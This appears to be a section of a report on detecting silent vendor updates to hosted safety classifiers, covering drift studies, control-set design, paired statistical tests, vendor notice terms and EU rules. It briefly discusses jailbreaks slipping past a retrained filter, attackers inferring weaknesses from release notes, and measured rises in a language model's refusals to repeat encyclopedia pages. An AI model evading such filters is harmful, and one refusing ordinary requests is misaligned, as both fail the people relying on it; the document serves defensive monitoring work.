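### Speech, sentiment and faces, 2020 to 2022

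In *Did the Model Change?* (2021), Chen, Cai and colleagues tested commercial services that recognise spoken words, judge whether a text is positive or negative, or label the emotion on a face. They ran each of twelve labelled datasets through three companies' services in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. In 12 of the 36 combinations, accuracy rose or fell by more than one percentage point. IBM's speech service lost 7 points on a set of spoken digits, partly because it mistook "four" for "five" more often.

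A single accuracy figure doesn't show that detail, so the researchers compared confusion matrices, which count how often each true label received each predicted label. Amazon's sentiment service had improved on Yelp reviews mainly by classifying more of the negative ones correctly, and had become slightly worse on the positive ones. A guardrail's matrix needs only two true labels, harmful and harmless, and shows whether a rise in accuracy came from fewer misses or fewer false positives, which have very different consequences for a deployer.

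Filling in a confusion matrix takes many paid calls. Chen and colleagues reduced the number by dividing the data into groups and sampling most from the groups where the answers varied. For a group that makes up a share *p* of the data, the ideal number of samples is proportional to *pσ*, where

*σ*² = 1 − Σ *q_j*²

and *q_j* is the share of the group that receives label *j*. If a classifier blocks every text in a group, *σ* is 0 and a couple of samples are enough. If it blocks half of them, *σ*² is 0.5, the maximum for two labels. For the same precision, this method needed between 51% and 94% fewer calls than ordinary sampling. It is a good argument for filling a control set with borderline texts.

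In *HAPI*, a later and larger collection, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,761,417 predictions from 2020 to 2022 and found shifts in more than 60% of 63 combinations of service and dataset. About 10% of Amazon's sentiment predictions on film reviews changed, but accuracy changed by only about 1%. With two labels, every changed prediction either corrects an error or introduces one, so the updates must have corrected roughly 5.5% of the predictions and introduced errors in roughly 4.5%, or the reverse.

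Confidence values also changed, sometimes in the opposite direction from accuracy. On one set of spoken digits, the average confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose by 31.7% between 2020 and 2021 while its accuracy fell by 1.5%. A customer who sent only low-confidence answers for human review would have sent fewer answers even though the service had become less accurate.

### Hosted language models

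A language model can give a different reply each time, so counting changed answers doesn't work. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compared two samples of replies to the same prompts. They measured the similarity *k* of two replies by counting the positions at which both have the same character or token. If *r* and *r′* are replies from a reference model, and *a* and *a′* are replies from the hosted one, the distance between the two models is

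*D* = E[*k*(*r*, *r′*)] + E[*k*(*a*, *a′*)] − 2E[*k*(*r*, *a*)].

If the models are the same, replies match across the two samples as often as within them, and *D* is close to zero. To see how large *D* can get by chance, a tester can shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times and recalculate *D* each time. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught about three in four altered models.

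In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 endpoints on which nine companies hosted Meta's Llama language models, with Meta's published weights as the reference. The outputs of eleven endpoints differed from those of the reference weights. Every endpoint at Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. The paper discloses this connection and reports that no provider saw the results before publication.

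These were chat models, not Llama Guard. But a deployer who rents Llama Guard can more easily compare the host's output with that of the published weights, because the output is a short verdict.

Gao and colleagues also found that training a model on code changed its continuations of Wikipedia articles enough for the test to detect. If safety classifiers behave similarly, an update aimed at one category of harm will probably change scores for the others too.

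A host can change a model the day after it passes a test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) therefore sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They recorded the logarithms of the probabilities that each model assigned to its most likely next tokens. These log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because the servers process each request alongside different traffic and on different machines.

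To avoid mistaking this noise for a change, they averaged 24 hourly readings and compared them with the next 24. They reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The hosts Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

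Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) used "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At temperature 0, an ordinary prompt gives the same first token every time, and a small change to the model usually doesn't affect it. A border input can give either of the tied tokens, and a small change to the model breaks the tie.

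The researchers found border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers varied. They then checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, using at most five prompts with three calls each, and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January, the company redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

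Both ideas apply to a guardrail service. The moderation score corresponds to the log probability, since it can change long before any decision does, and a text that scores just below the threshold τ corresponds to a border input. Border inputs for one model were almost useless for finding those of another. A deployer should therefore expect to need new borderline texts after a real update, because many of the old ones will no longer score close to τ.

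### Safety classifiers

Pozzobon and colleagues' rescoring of Perspective compared two dates more than two years apart. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, using omni-moderation-latest, roughly once a week in the summer of 2025. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, from gun policy to China's one-child policy, and fixed the revision of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results. Some pages belong to several topics, so a complete run has 3,774 items. They compared the results with those of text-moderation-latest, which they dated to July 2024 by matching its answers to older records.

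The old model flagged 12 encyclopedia articles, and the replacement OpenAI had announced flagged 90, mostly for violence. In the nine complete runs from 27 June to 1 September 2025, the new model flagged 89 or 90 articles every time. This is the best evidence against the suspicion, voiced on OpenAI's forum, that the company quietly adjusts the model between releases. It isn't conclusive, because the runs cover only ten weeks and the great majority of the articles were probably far from a flagging threshold.

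Dai and colleagues also tracked refusals by language models, which varied much more. GPT-4.1's refusals to repeat pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks, but each topic has at most about ten pages, so the rise may amount to four pages. A deployer who splits a control set into many small categories will see similarly large percentage changes from a few changed results.

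Some guardrails classify a text using its embedding, a list of numbers that another model produces to represent the text internally. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that such classifiers can collapse when the embeddings shift by only 1% to 2%, and that their confidence values become meaningless. The experiment used artificial shifts and didn't test hosted services, but a vendor that upgrades the embedding model could still break a guardrail without changing the classifier itself.

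*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) comes closer to what a deployer experiences, because it sets a classifier's threshold on the old model and evaluates the classifier on the new one. As a control, the researchers ran identical weights on two generations of GPU. The ratio they used to measure damage stayed within 0.3% of 1, and they counted only a doubling or halving as damage. A hardware change alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large shift in a guardrail's decisions, at least for classifiers of this type.

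### How much an unchanged service varies

Before treating a changed decision as evidence of an update, a deployer needs to know how often the service returns different decisions for the same input on the same day. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports no variation in the F1 scores of Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint over five runs. *BELLS-O* (2026) reports that omni-moderation's accuracy on 1,400 prompts varied by about 0.1 points. These are aggregate scores, though, so they can stay the same when individual decisions change in opposite directions.

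*SITO* (2026) counts individual decisions instead. It sent 2,332 cases to a commercial text-safety service three times, and 74 of them (3.2%) got a different decision in at least one run. Because the decisions were yes-or-no, each of those 74 cases split two to one, so two of the three pairs of runs disagreed on it. On average, two runs differed on about 49 cases, or 2.1%. A 400-text control set with the same mix of cases would show about eight changes from one day to the next even without an update.

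Results vary most on borderline texts. When Dai and colleagues followed up an apparent rise in GPT-4.1's abortion-related refusals, they repeated four prompts 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", their control. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused it in the scheduled runs. A single call with a borderline text gives little information, so a deployer should repeat the whole control set, perhaps five times on the first day and occasionally afterwards, to learn how much the results normally vary.

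### Building a control set

Suppose a deployer blocks texts that score 0.40 or more, and 1% of its messages score between 0.30 and 0.50. A random sample of 400 messages contains about four from this band. If an update lowers every score by 0.02, only texts that scored between 0.40 and 0.42 go from blocked to allowed, and the sample will probably contain no such texts. A control set of 240 texts spread evenly across the band contains about 24 of them.

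The other 160 texts can be clear cases, half of them harmful and half harmless. Their results rarely change after a small update, but they expose a serious fault. If the service begins to give every text a score of 0.01, all 80 harmful texts pass on the same day. Sending five of the harmful texts every few minutes would reveal the fault sooner.

The control set overstates how many decisions change in ordinary traffic, so a deployer has to correct for that before reporting a number. In the example, the update changes the decisions on 24 of the 240 borderline texts, or 10%. Those texts represent 1% of the traffic, so the update changes about 0.1% of real decisions, or 100 a day for an application that handles 100,000 messages a day.

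A few details of the design affect the results:

- Each category and language the deployer cares about needs its own borderline texts, because each has its own scores near τ.
- The run that selects the texts should not also serve as the baseline. A text selected for scoring 0.401 may have reached the threshold by luck, and the next run will correct the luck and look like a change.
- The calls should use the same model name, account, region and settings as the live application. Google once served different Gemini models under one name on two of its platforms.
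- Near-duplicates count as one text. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that keeps variants of the same attack together when it divides its test data, and the same grouping stops twelve rewordings of one insult from passing for twelve independent changes.

If a vendor trains on the texts its customers submit, it may eventually train on the control set, so the deployer should opt out where possible. A vendor that caches answers could also return an old score after replacing the model. To guard against this, the deployer can score a reserve of texts on the first day and each month resend a few that it hasn't resent before.

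Daily rescoring is cheap. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, and at Cloudflare's price for Llama Guard 3, 400 checks of 500 tokens each cost about ten cents in total. Dai and colleagues estimated a cost of $11,180 to $14,300 a year for weekly runs in which three language models had to repeat whole articles.

### What to log

For every control text, the deployer should store the scores, the flag, the time, the model name requested and the model name returned. The time matters most when the response repeats only an alias, as omni-moderation's response may. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests for language models, records the model name and the time for hosted models.

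Together, these records can narrow down the cause of a change:

| What changes | Likely cause | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The returned model name | The vendor pointed the requested name at another model | A response that repeats the alias |
| Scores on the control set | A retrained model, or a fault in how the service reads the text | A control set without the affected kind of text |
| Flags on the control set, with the same scores | A new vendor threshold | Logs that keep only the scores |
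| The share of requests not checked | An outage, a timeout or a quota | Code that counts a missing answer as a pass |
| The live block rate, with a steady control set | Users sending different texts | An opposite change in another category |

The last row is the reason to monitor both live traffic and fixed texts. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes monitors for changes in what users write. In one experiment with online comments, the monitor for the overall distribution stayed below its alarm level, while the share of attacks on people's identity rose by about three percentage points and set off the monitor for that category. The classifier had not changed, but a deployer who watched only the number of blocks might have blamed the vendor.

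Items that passed and items that were not checked need separate counts, even in the control set. The run that Dai and colleagues made on 4 August 2025 covered only 2,895 of the 3,774 items, and the endpoint flagged 62. Counting the missing 879 as passed would put the flag rate at 1.6%, down from 2.4% a week earlier, and make the model look much more lenient. Dividing by the items actually checked gives 2.1%. That rate still isn't quite comparable with the earlier one, because the missing pages may have included more than their share of violent ones. A sound comparison uses only texts that the service scored in both runs.

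### A test on paired decisions

Suppose the control set has 400 texts, and the service scored all of them in both the baseline run and today's run:

| | Blocked today | Passed today |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked in the baseline | 188 | 12 |
| Passed in the baseline | 2 | 198 |

The 386 texts with the same decision both times give no information about the direction of a change. If the classifier hasn't changed and the 14 differences are noise, each is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that 14 tosses give two or fewer of one particular side is

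(1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 2¹⁴ = 106 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.0065.

The three numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one and two. A split this uneven in the other direction would be just as likely, so the deployer doubles the result and gets a two-sided p-value of about 0.013. This is the exact form of McNemar's test.

The same event barely changes the total block rate. Of the 400 texts, the application blocked 200 in the baseline and 190 today, because twelve left the blocked group and two joined it. The rate therefore fell from 50% to 47.5%. Someone who treated the two runs as separate samples of 400 and compared only the rates would get a p-value of about 0.48 and conclude that nothing had happened. That calculation allows for differences between the texts in the two samples, but both runs used the same texts, so pairing them removes this source of noise.

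Opposite changes can cancel out. If 12 texts go from blocked to passed and another 12 go from passed to blocked, a dashboard shows a 50% block rate on both days. The paired test also misses the change, because a 12 to 12 split is consistent with chance. A new model that blocks less violent content and more harassment could easily produce this pattern.

The deployer therefore needs a second number, the share of texts whose decision changed in either direction. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language-model systems, defines it for two versions *t* and *t* + 1 as

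*D* = P(*g_t*(*x*) ≠ *g_t+1*(*x*)),

where *g_t*(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*. Here *D* is 24 ÷ 400, or 6%. Whether that is a lot depends on the repeated runs. If two runs on the same day usually differ on three texts, 24 is a clear signal, but if they usually differ on 20, it isn't. Running the paired test separately for each category can then show which ones moved in opposite directions.

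### False alarms and blind spots

A p-value of 0.013 would be fairly strong evidence from a single planned comparison. But a deployer who runs the test every day could see a p-value that low on up to five days a year even if the service never changed. Testing thirteen categories daily with a 5% cut-off could produce more than 200 false alarms a year, and whoever receives them will soon stop reading them.

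The simplest remedy is to rescore the whole set and alert only if the difference persists. Chauvin and colleagues required a shift on a border input to last at least four days, which filters out short-lived faults but delays alerts about real updates. Lowering the cut-off to 0.001 also helps but misses smaller changes.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) offers a more formal solution, a test that adds up evidence as results arrive and limits the chance of a false alarm across the entire series, however often someone looks. It also has a tolerance setting, so a deployer can ignore changes too small to matter. The test suits monitoring that runs indefinitely, although it takes more statistical work to set up than a coin-toss calculation.

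Whichever test the deployer uses, it can't detect a change that affects only texts outside the control set. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test from *Model Equality Testing* to check companies that resell access to well-known models, and warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested. An English control set would have missed the change in Azure's ratings that LG reported for two requests in Korean. A year-old set also lacks the latest slang, scams and jailbreaks. Adding new texts each month helps, provided the deployer keeps the old ones, because only those have earlier results to compare against.

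### Whether the change does harm

To find out whether the classifier got worse, people have to label the texts whose decisions changed, as in a planned migration, because neither a low p-value nor a high *D* shows this. The worked example has only 14 such texts. Suppose people judge nine of the 12 released texts harmless and three harmful, and both newly blocked texts harmful. The update then corrected 11 decisions and introduced three errors.

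*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls such spoiled decisions "negative flips". The paper examines whether easily obtained signals, such as a model's confidence, can predict which items will flip, and finds none that does so universally. A deployer therefore can't count on finding the three spoiled decisions without reading the texts.

The right response depends on which texts changed and how far their scores fell. If the three harmful texts now score between 0.37 and 0.39, lowering τ to 0.37 blocks them again, along with any harmless texts in that range. If one of them encourages self-harm and has dropped from 0.45 to 0.05, no reasonable threshold will catch it, and the deployer needs another check for that kind of message.

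## What vendors' notice policies, contracts and regulation require

As of late 2026, when a vendor changes a guardrail, most deployers have no clear right to hear about it from the vendor before they find it themselves with a control set. Vendors' written terms mostly cover withdrawal and uptime, not retraining. The European rules that come closest to requiring notice apply to financial firms and, from December 2027, to certain high-risk AI systems.

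### Notice of retirement

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants such as its Codex coding models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. In August 2026, it still promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but the November edition of the policy omits that sentence.

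OpenAI's notice policy doesn't mention moderation models. Omni-moderation is not a preview, so its users can presumably expect six months' notice, or three if OpenAI considers it a specialised variant of GPT-4o. Users of text-moderation got six months' notice in 2025.

It is safer to assume three months' notice, because OpenAI has recently given less than its policy suggests. It gave only three months for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots it deprecated in October 2026. Neither model appears to be a preview or a specialised variant, and OpenAI's list includes no safety or compliance reason.

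The policy covers only retirement, so OpenAI could point omni-moderation-latest at a retrained model at any time without violating the policy. OpenAI also reserves the right in its moderation guide to keep upgrading the underlying model.

### Notice of retraining

Google makes more detailed commitments for Model Armor. In May 2026 it introduced numbered filter versions, which Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* explains. A deployer can name a version in its template or use an alias, either "Latest" for the newest filters or "Stable", the default, for production. When a new version becomes Stable, the old one remains available for 90 days. Model Armor's interface returns the version number and release date with each result, and adds a warning 30 days before a version retires. Once a version retires, Model Armor uses the Stable version for any template that still names it, so requests keep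 working but with a different filter.

Deployers on the default setting got several weeks' notice of the first switch. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Google announced on 3 August that version 3 would become Stable on 31 August. It later postponed the switch, then made it in most regions on 18 September. The Seoul region stayed on version 1, so the same template settings can give different results in Seoul and Tokyo.

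Pinning a version number doesn't fully prevent changes to the filter, though. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists an upgrade to prompt-injection detection on 12 November under version 4, which had been available since September. Version 4 was still the Latest version, which Google warns changes frequently, but Google also tells deployers they can pin a number such as v4 to get unchanged behaviour. A deployer who pinned v4 in October would apparently have had a different filter by mid-November.

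The Stable version may have changed too. On 9 October, Google announced better prompt-injection detection for emails and other Workspace data in version 3 and later, on its US and EU multi-region endpoints. Customers can't choose a version of the filters for sensitive data and malicious web addresses.

Microsoft offers less notice, and its overview of Azure's content filter doesn't promise a public changelog. In July 2025, one customer's prompt, which asked GPT-4 to turn an incident report into structured data, triggered Azure's self-harm filter about 60% of the time. By mid-August, the same prompt passed consistently with the same settings. In *updates to content filtering*, the customer asked for a timeline of filter changes, worried that another "stealth" change would bring the problem back. A volunteer moderator, not a Microsoft employee, answered that no public changelog exists.

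AWS makes no promise of advance notice in its explanation of Bedrock Guardrails, whose models it updates automatically.

### Whether an unfiltered reply counts as downtime

A service-level agreement is a contract term that promises a level of service, usually uptime, and credits customers if the vendor misses it. Microsoft (2025) promises 99.9% uptime for standard Azure AI Foundry models that it sells directly, and measures it by the share of requests that return an error code. When Azure's filter fails, the reply arrives unfiltered with status 200, which counts as a success under Microsoft's definitions. A customer could argue that the error object inside the reply also indicates a failed operation, because Microsoft gives server error codes only as an example of one, but this argument looks weak when the same reply carries a success code.

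Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* promises 99.5% uptime for Gemini and counts only status codes in the 500s as errors, so a reply returned without Model Armor screening doesn't count as downtime. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) promises 99.9% uptime, counts only 500 errors and doesn't mention Guardrails.

Suppose a deployer spends $10,000 a month on a model with a built-in filter, and the filter is down for 36 hours of a 30-day month. If every request in those hours returns status 500, uptime is

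1 − 36 ÷ 720 = 95%.

At that level, all three companies would credit 25% of the bill, or $2,500. If every request returns an unfiltered reply with status 200, uptime is 100% and the credit is zero. Under these agreements, a filter failure therefore costs the vendor more when the service fails closed than when it lets unfiltered replies through.

Failing closed doesn't guarantee a credit either. When Gemini's safety filter lost capacity in February 2026, many customers got status 429 rather than an error in the 500s. Even if every request had returned a 500 for the full hour and 58 minutes, uptime for a 30-day month would have been about 99.7%, which is above Google's current target.

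Model Armor seems to have no uptime promise. Google Cloud's September 2026 list of service-level agreements does not include it, and the *Service Level Agreement* for Security Command Center, a related product, does not name it. That agreement counts downtime only when every valid request fails for at least five minutes.

| Guardrail service | Can a deployer fix the classifier? | Promised notice of retraining | Does an unfiltered reply count as downtime? |
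|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Yes, with a snapshot | None in the moderation guide | No uptime promise in the guide |
| Azure OpenAI filter | No documented way | None in the filter overview | Apparently not |
| Google Model Armor | Partly, with a version number | 90 days to leave an old Stable version | No, under Gemini's agreement |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Only its settings | None in the service guide | No |

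Vendors can make promises about a classifier's results, as Microsoft does in an appendix to its agreement that covers virus detection, spam effectiveness and false positives in its email filtering. Spam is an easier case because customers largely agree on what it is, whereas a game studio and a children's charity may disagree about what counts as violent. Even so, a vendor and a deployer could agree on a set of test texts and a maximum error rate for them.

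### Why vendors disclose little

AWS says it updates automatically partly to address new attack vectors. If a vendor waited six months to block a phrasing that gets past its filter, every application that uses the filter would be exposed in the meantime. Google similarly reserves the right to promote a new filter version when a critical threat requires it.

Vendors also want to avoid helping attackers. In April 2026, Google removed the names of security vendors and threat signatures from Model Armor's antivirus results "to enhance security". An attacker who knows which signature matched a file can alter the matching part and try again.

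A version number helps an attacker much less than detection details would. An attacker can't learn from "v4" which phrasing will get past the filter, and can detect a change anyway by resending old prompts. Google hides the antivirus signatures but returns the filter version in the same product's responses, so it evidently sees a difference between disclosing the two.

The release notes of guardrail vendor Lakera, *Container version* (2026), show that a useful notice can be short. Lakera uses one line to announce a retrained prompt-injection model with better coverage of new attack variants, and another to announce a content-moderation update based on customer feedback. This is enough for deployers to know they should rerun their tests, but reveals almost nothing about how to bypass the guardrails.

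More detailed notes carry some risk. Google's November entry reports better detection of indirect prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden in material such as a web page. A reader could infer that version 3, still the default in most regions, is weaker against it. Security is therefore a fairly strong argument against publishing detailed notes and keeping old versions available for long, but a weak one against publishing a version number and a date. The need for speed justifies skipping advance notice in an emergency, but the vendor can still announce the update when releasing it.

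### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. The Act defines a "provider" as an organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system. A bank that builds a chatbot for its own customers is both the provider and the deployer.

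Three parts of the Act matter most for a rented classifier:

- Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, a duty called post-market monitoring.
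- Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

None of these duties applies yet to a credit-assessment chatbot. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The leasing association Leaseurope reports that the start date for high-risk AI embedded in products is 2 August 2028.

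Article 25(4) plausibly covers a free moderation endpoint. The article exempts tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, but "free" refers to the licence, not just the price. OpenAI charges nothing for its endpoint but hasn't released the model, so the exemption doesn't seem to apply. OpenAI could reply that it offers a general service and never agreed to supply a part for anyone's credit system, an argument the Act doesn't directly settle.

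Even if the article covers the endpoint, a bank can't force OpenAI to sign the agreement it wants. OpenAI's standard online terms might count as a written agreement, but they would have to contain the information the bank needs. If they don't, the bank may have to find another supplier. Most chatbots aren't high-risk, so the article doesn't apply to them.

### DORA and the NIST framework

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, regulates how banks, insurers and other financial firms use outsourced technology. Its definition of technology services covers digital services provided on an ongoing basis, regardless of price, so a free endpoint that a bank calls every day plausibly qualifies.

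Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it outsources. Article 9 requires it to record, test, assess and approve changes to its technology systems. Article 30 lists what the bank's contracts with technology vendors must contain, including service levels and termination rights. Contracts for "critical or important" functions need further terms, such as measurable performance targets, a right to audit and an exit plan. They must also require the vendor to report developments that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels.

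DORA affects most vendors only through these contracts, but European supervisors can designate technology companies as critical and oversee them directly. The first list, from November 2025, includes the European businesses of Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS but not OpenAI.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, though a contract or another rule can make parts of it binding. Item GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency processes for failures or incidents in third-party data or AI systems "deemed to be high-risk". The organisation using the framework decides which systems those are. NIST's later guidance on generative AI recommends testing fallbacks, which can include having people do the work by hand.

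### A bank's filter changes overnight

Suppose an EU bank has built a chatbot that answers questions about accounts, and a vendor's classifier checks each message. On Monday night the vendor retrains the classifier without telling anyone. On Tuesday it blocks customers who write "I'm drowning in debt" because it now scores the phrase as self-harm. It also lets through some jailbreaks that it used to stop. The classifier still returns status 200 for every request.

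The bank is considering a second version of the chatbot that would also assess loan applicants. The rules would then apply as follows:

| Rule | What the bank must do | What the vendor must do | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, account chatbot | Make sure customers know they are talking to an AI system | Nothing specific to the retraining | Changes to the filter |
| AI Act, loan chatbot, from December 2027 | Monitor performance and decide whether the change is a substantial modification | Sign a written agreement on information and assistance | Whether that includes notice of retraining, and how early |
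| DORA, either chatbot | Manage changes and keep the required contract terms | Follow the contract, with direct oversight if designated critical | Whether retraining inside the vendor's model is a change the bank must approve |
| NIST's GOVERN 6.2 | Nothing compulsory; if it adopts the framework, prepare a contingency plan | Nothing | Whether a filter that works but judges differently has "failed" |

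The duty to tell customers about the AI already applies. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, confirms that the postponement doesn't cover it.

DORA comes closest to requiring a warning before Monday night, but only if the service supports a critical or important function and the contract includes the right service level. The account chatbot probably doesn't qualify unless customers depend on it for something essential, such as reporting a stolen card. A 99.9% uptime guarantee alone wouldn't require notice, because the retrained classifier still meets it. If the contract also guarantees that the classifier will catch at least 95% of an agreed set of harmful messages, an update that might reduce detection below that level arguably requires notice.

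The bank could ask for more explicit terms: a version number in every response, ten working days' notice of ordinary updates and same-day notice of emergency ones. A large bank might get them, but a small one that accepts a vendor's standard terms probably won't, and will have to rely on its own control set.

In its first conformity assessment for the loan chatbot, the bank can plan for the filter being retrained. It might state that the vendor may update the filter as long as the new version misses no more than 5% of the bank's test messages. An update within that limit probably isn't a substantial modification, because the bank planned for it in the assessment. Without such a plan, the bank has to determine whether the new filter affects compliance, for instance with the Act's accuracy and cybersecurity requirements, which the additional jailbreaks could well affect. If the change is substantial,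 the bank does the new assessment itself, because the Act doesn't require an outside body for credit systems.

It's less clear who made the modification. Under Article 25(1), a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Read literally, this might make the filter's vendor responsible for a loan chatbot it doesn't know about. On a narrower reading, the vendor changed its own service, and the bank changed the chatbot by continuing to use that service. The text supports either reading, so the bank should settle the practical duties in its contract.

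The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that were in service before the new start date until their design changes significantly. It doesn't specify whether an update to a hosted filter counts as a significant change. A bank that launches its loan chatbot in 2027 could therefore face the full duties sooner than it expected because of a filter update it didn't choose.

### Test results in a safety case

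A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The bank's might include a test in which the classifier missed 6 of 300 harmful messages, or 2%, with a 95% confidence interval extending to about 4.3%. That interval accounts for chance in which messages the bank tested, but not for Monday night's update, which replaced the version the bank had tested.

Whether the argument still holds depends on how much of it rests on the filter. Let *m* be the filter's miss rate and *h* the share of missed messages to which the language model gives a harmful reply. The share of harmful messages that get a harmful reply is then *mh*. If *h* is 10% and the bank accepts a share of at most 0.5%, the filter can miss up to

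*m* = 0.005 ÷ 0.10 = 5%.

With the old filter, 0.2% of harmful messages got a harmful reply. If the retrained one misses 7% of them, that share rises to 0.7%, and the bank can no longer claim to meet its limit. The calculation also assumes that *h* stays at 10%, but *h* will probably rise if the messages that now get through are jailbreaks designed to work on the language model as well.

The bank can write the safety case so that it doesn't depend on one version of the filter. It records the version or, if there is no number, the date of the test. It reruns the 300 messages daily and switches to a restricted mode if the filter misses more than 15 of them. The bank then claims that it will detect a serious decline within about a day, which it can check by weakening the filter in a test copy. If each response included a version number, the bank could start the rerun as soon as the number changed,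 but it would still need the daily run to catch updates that the vendor makes under the same number.
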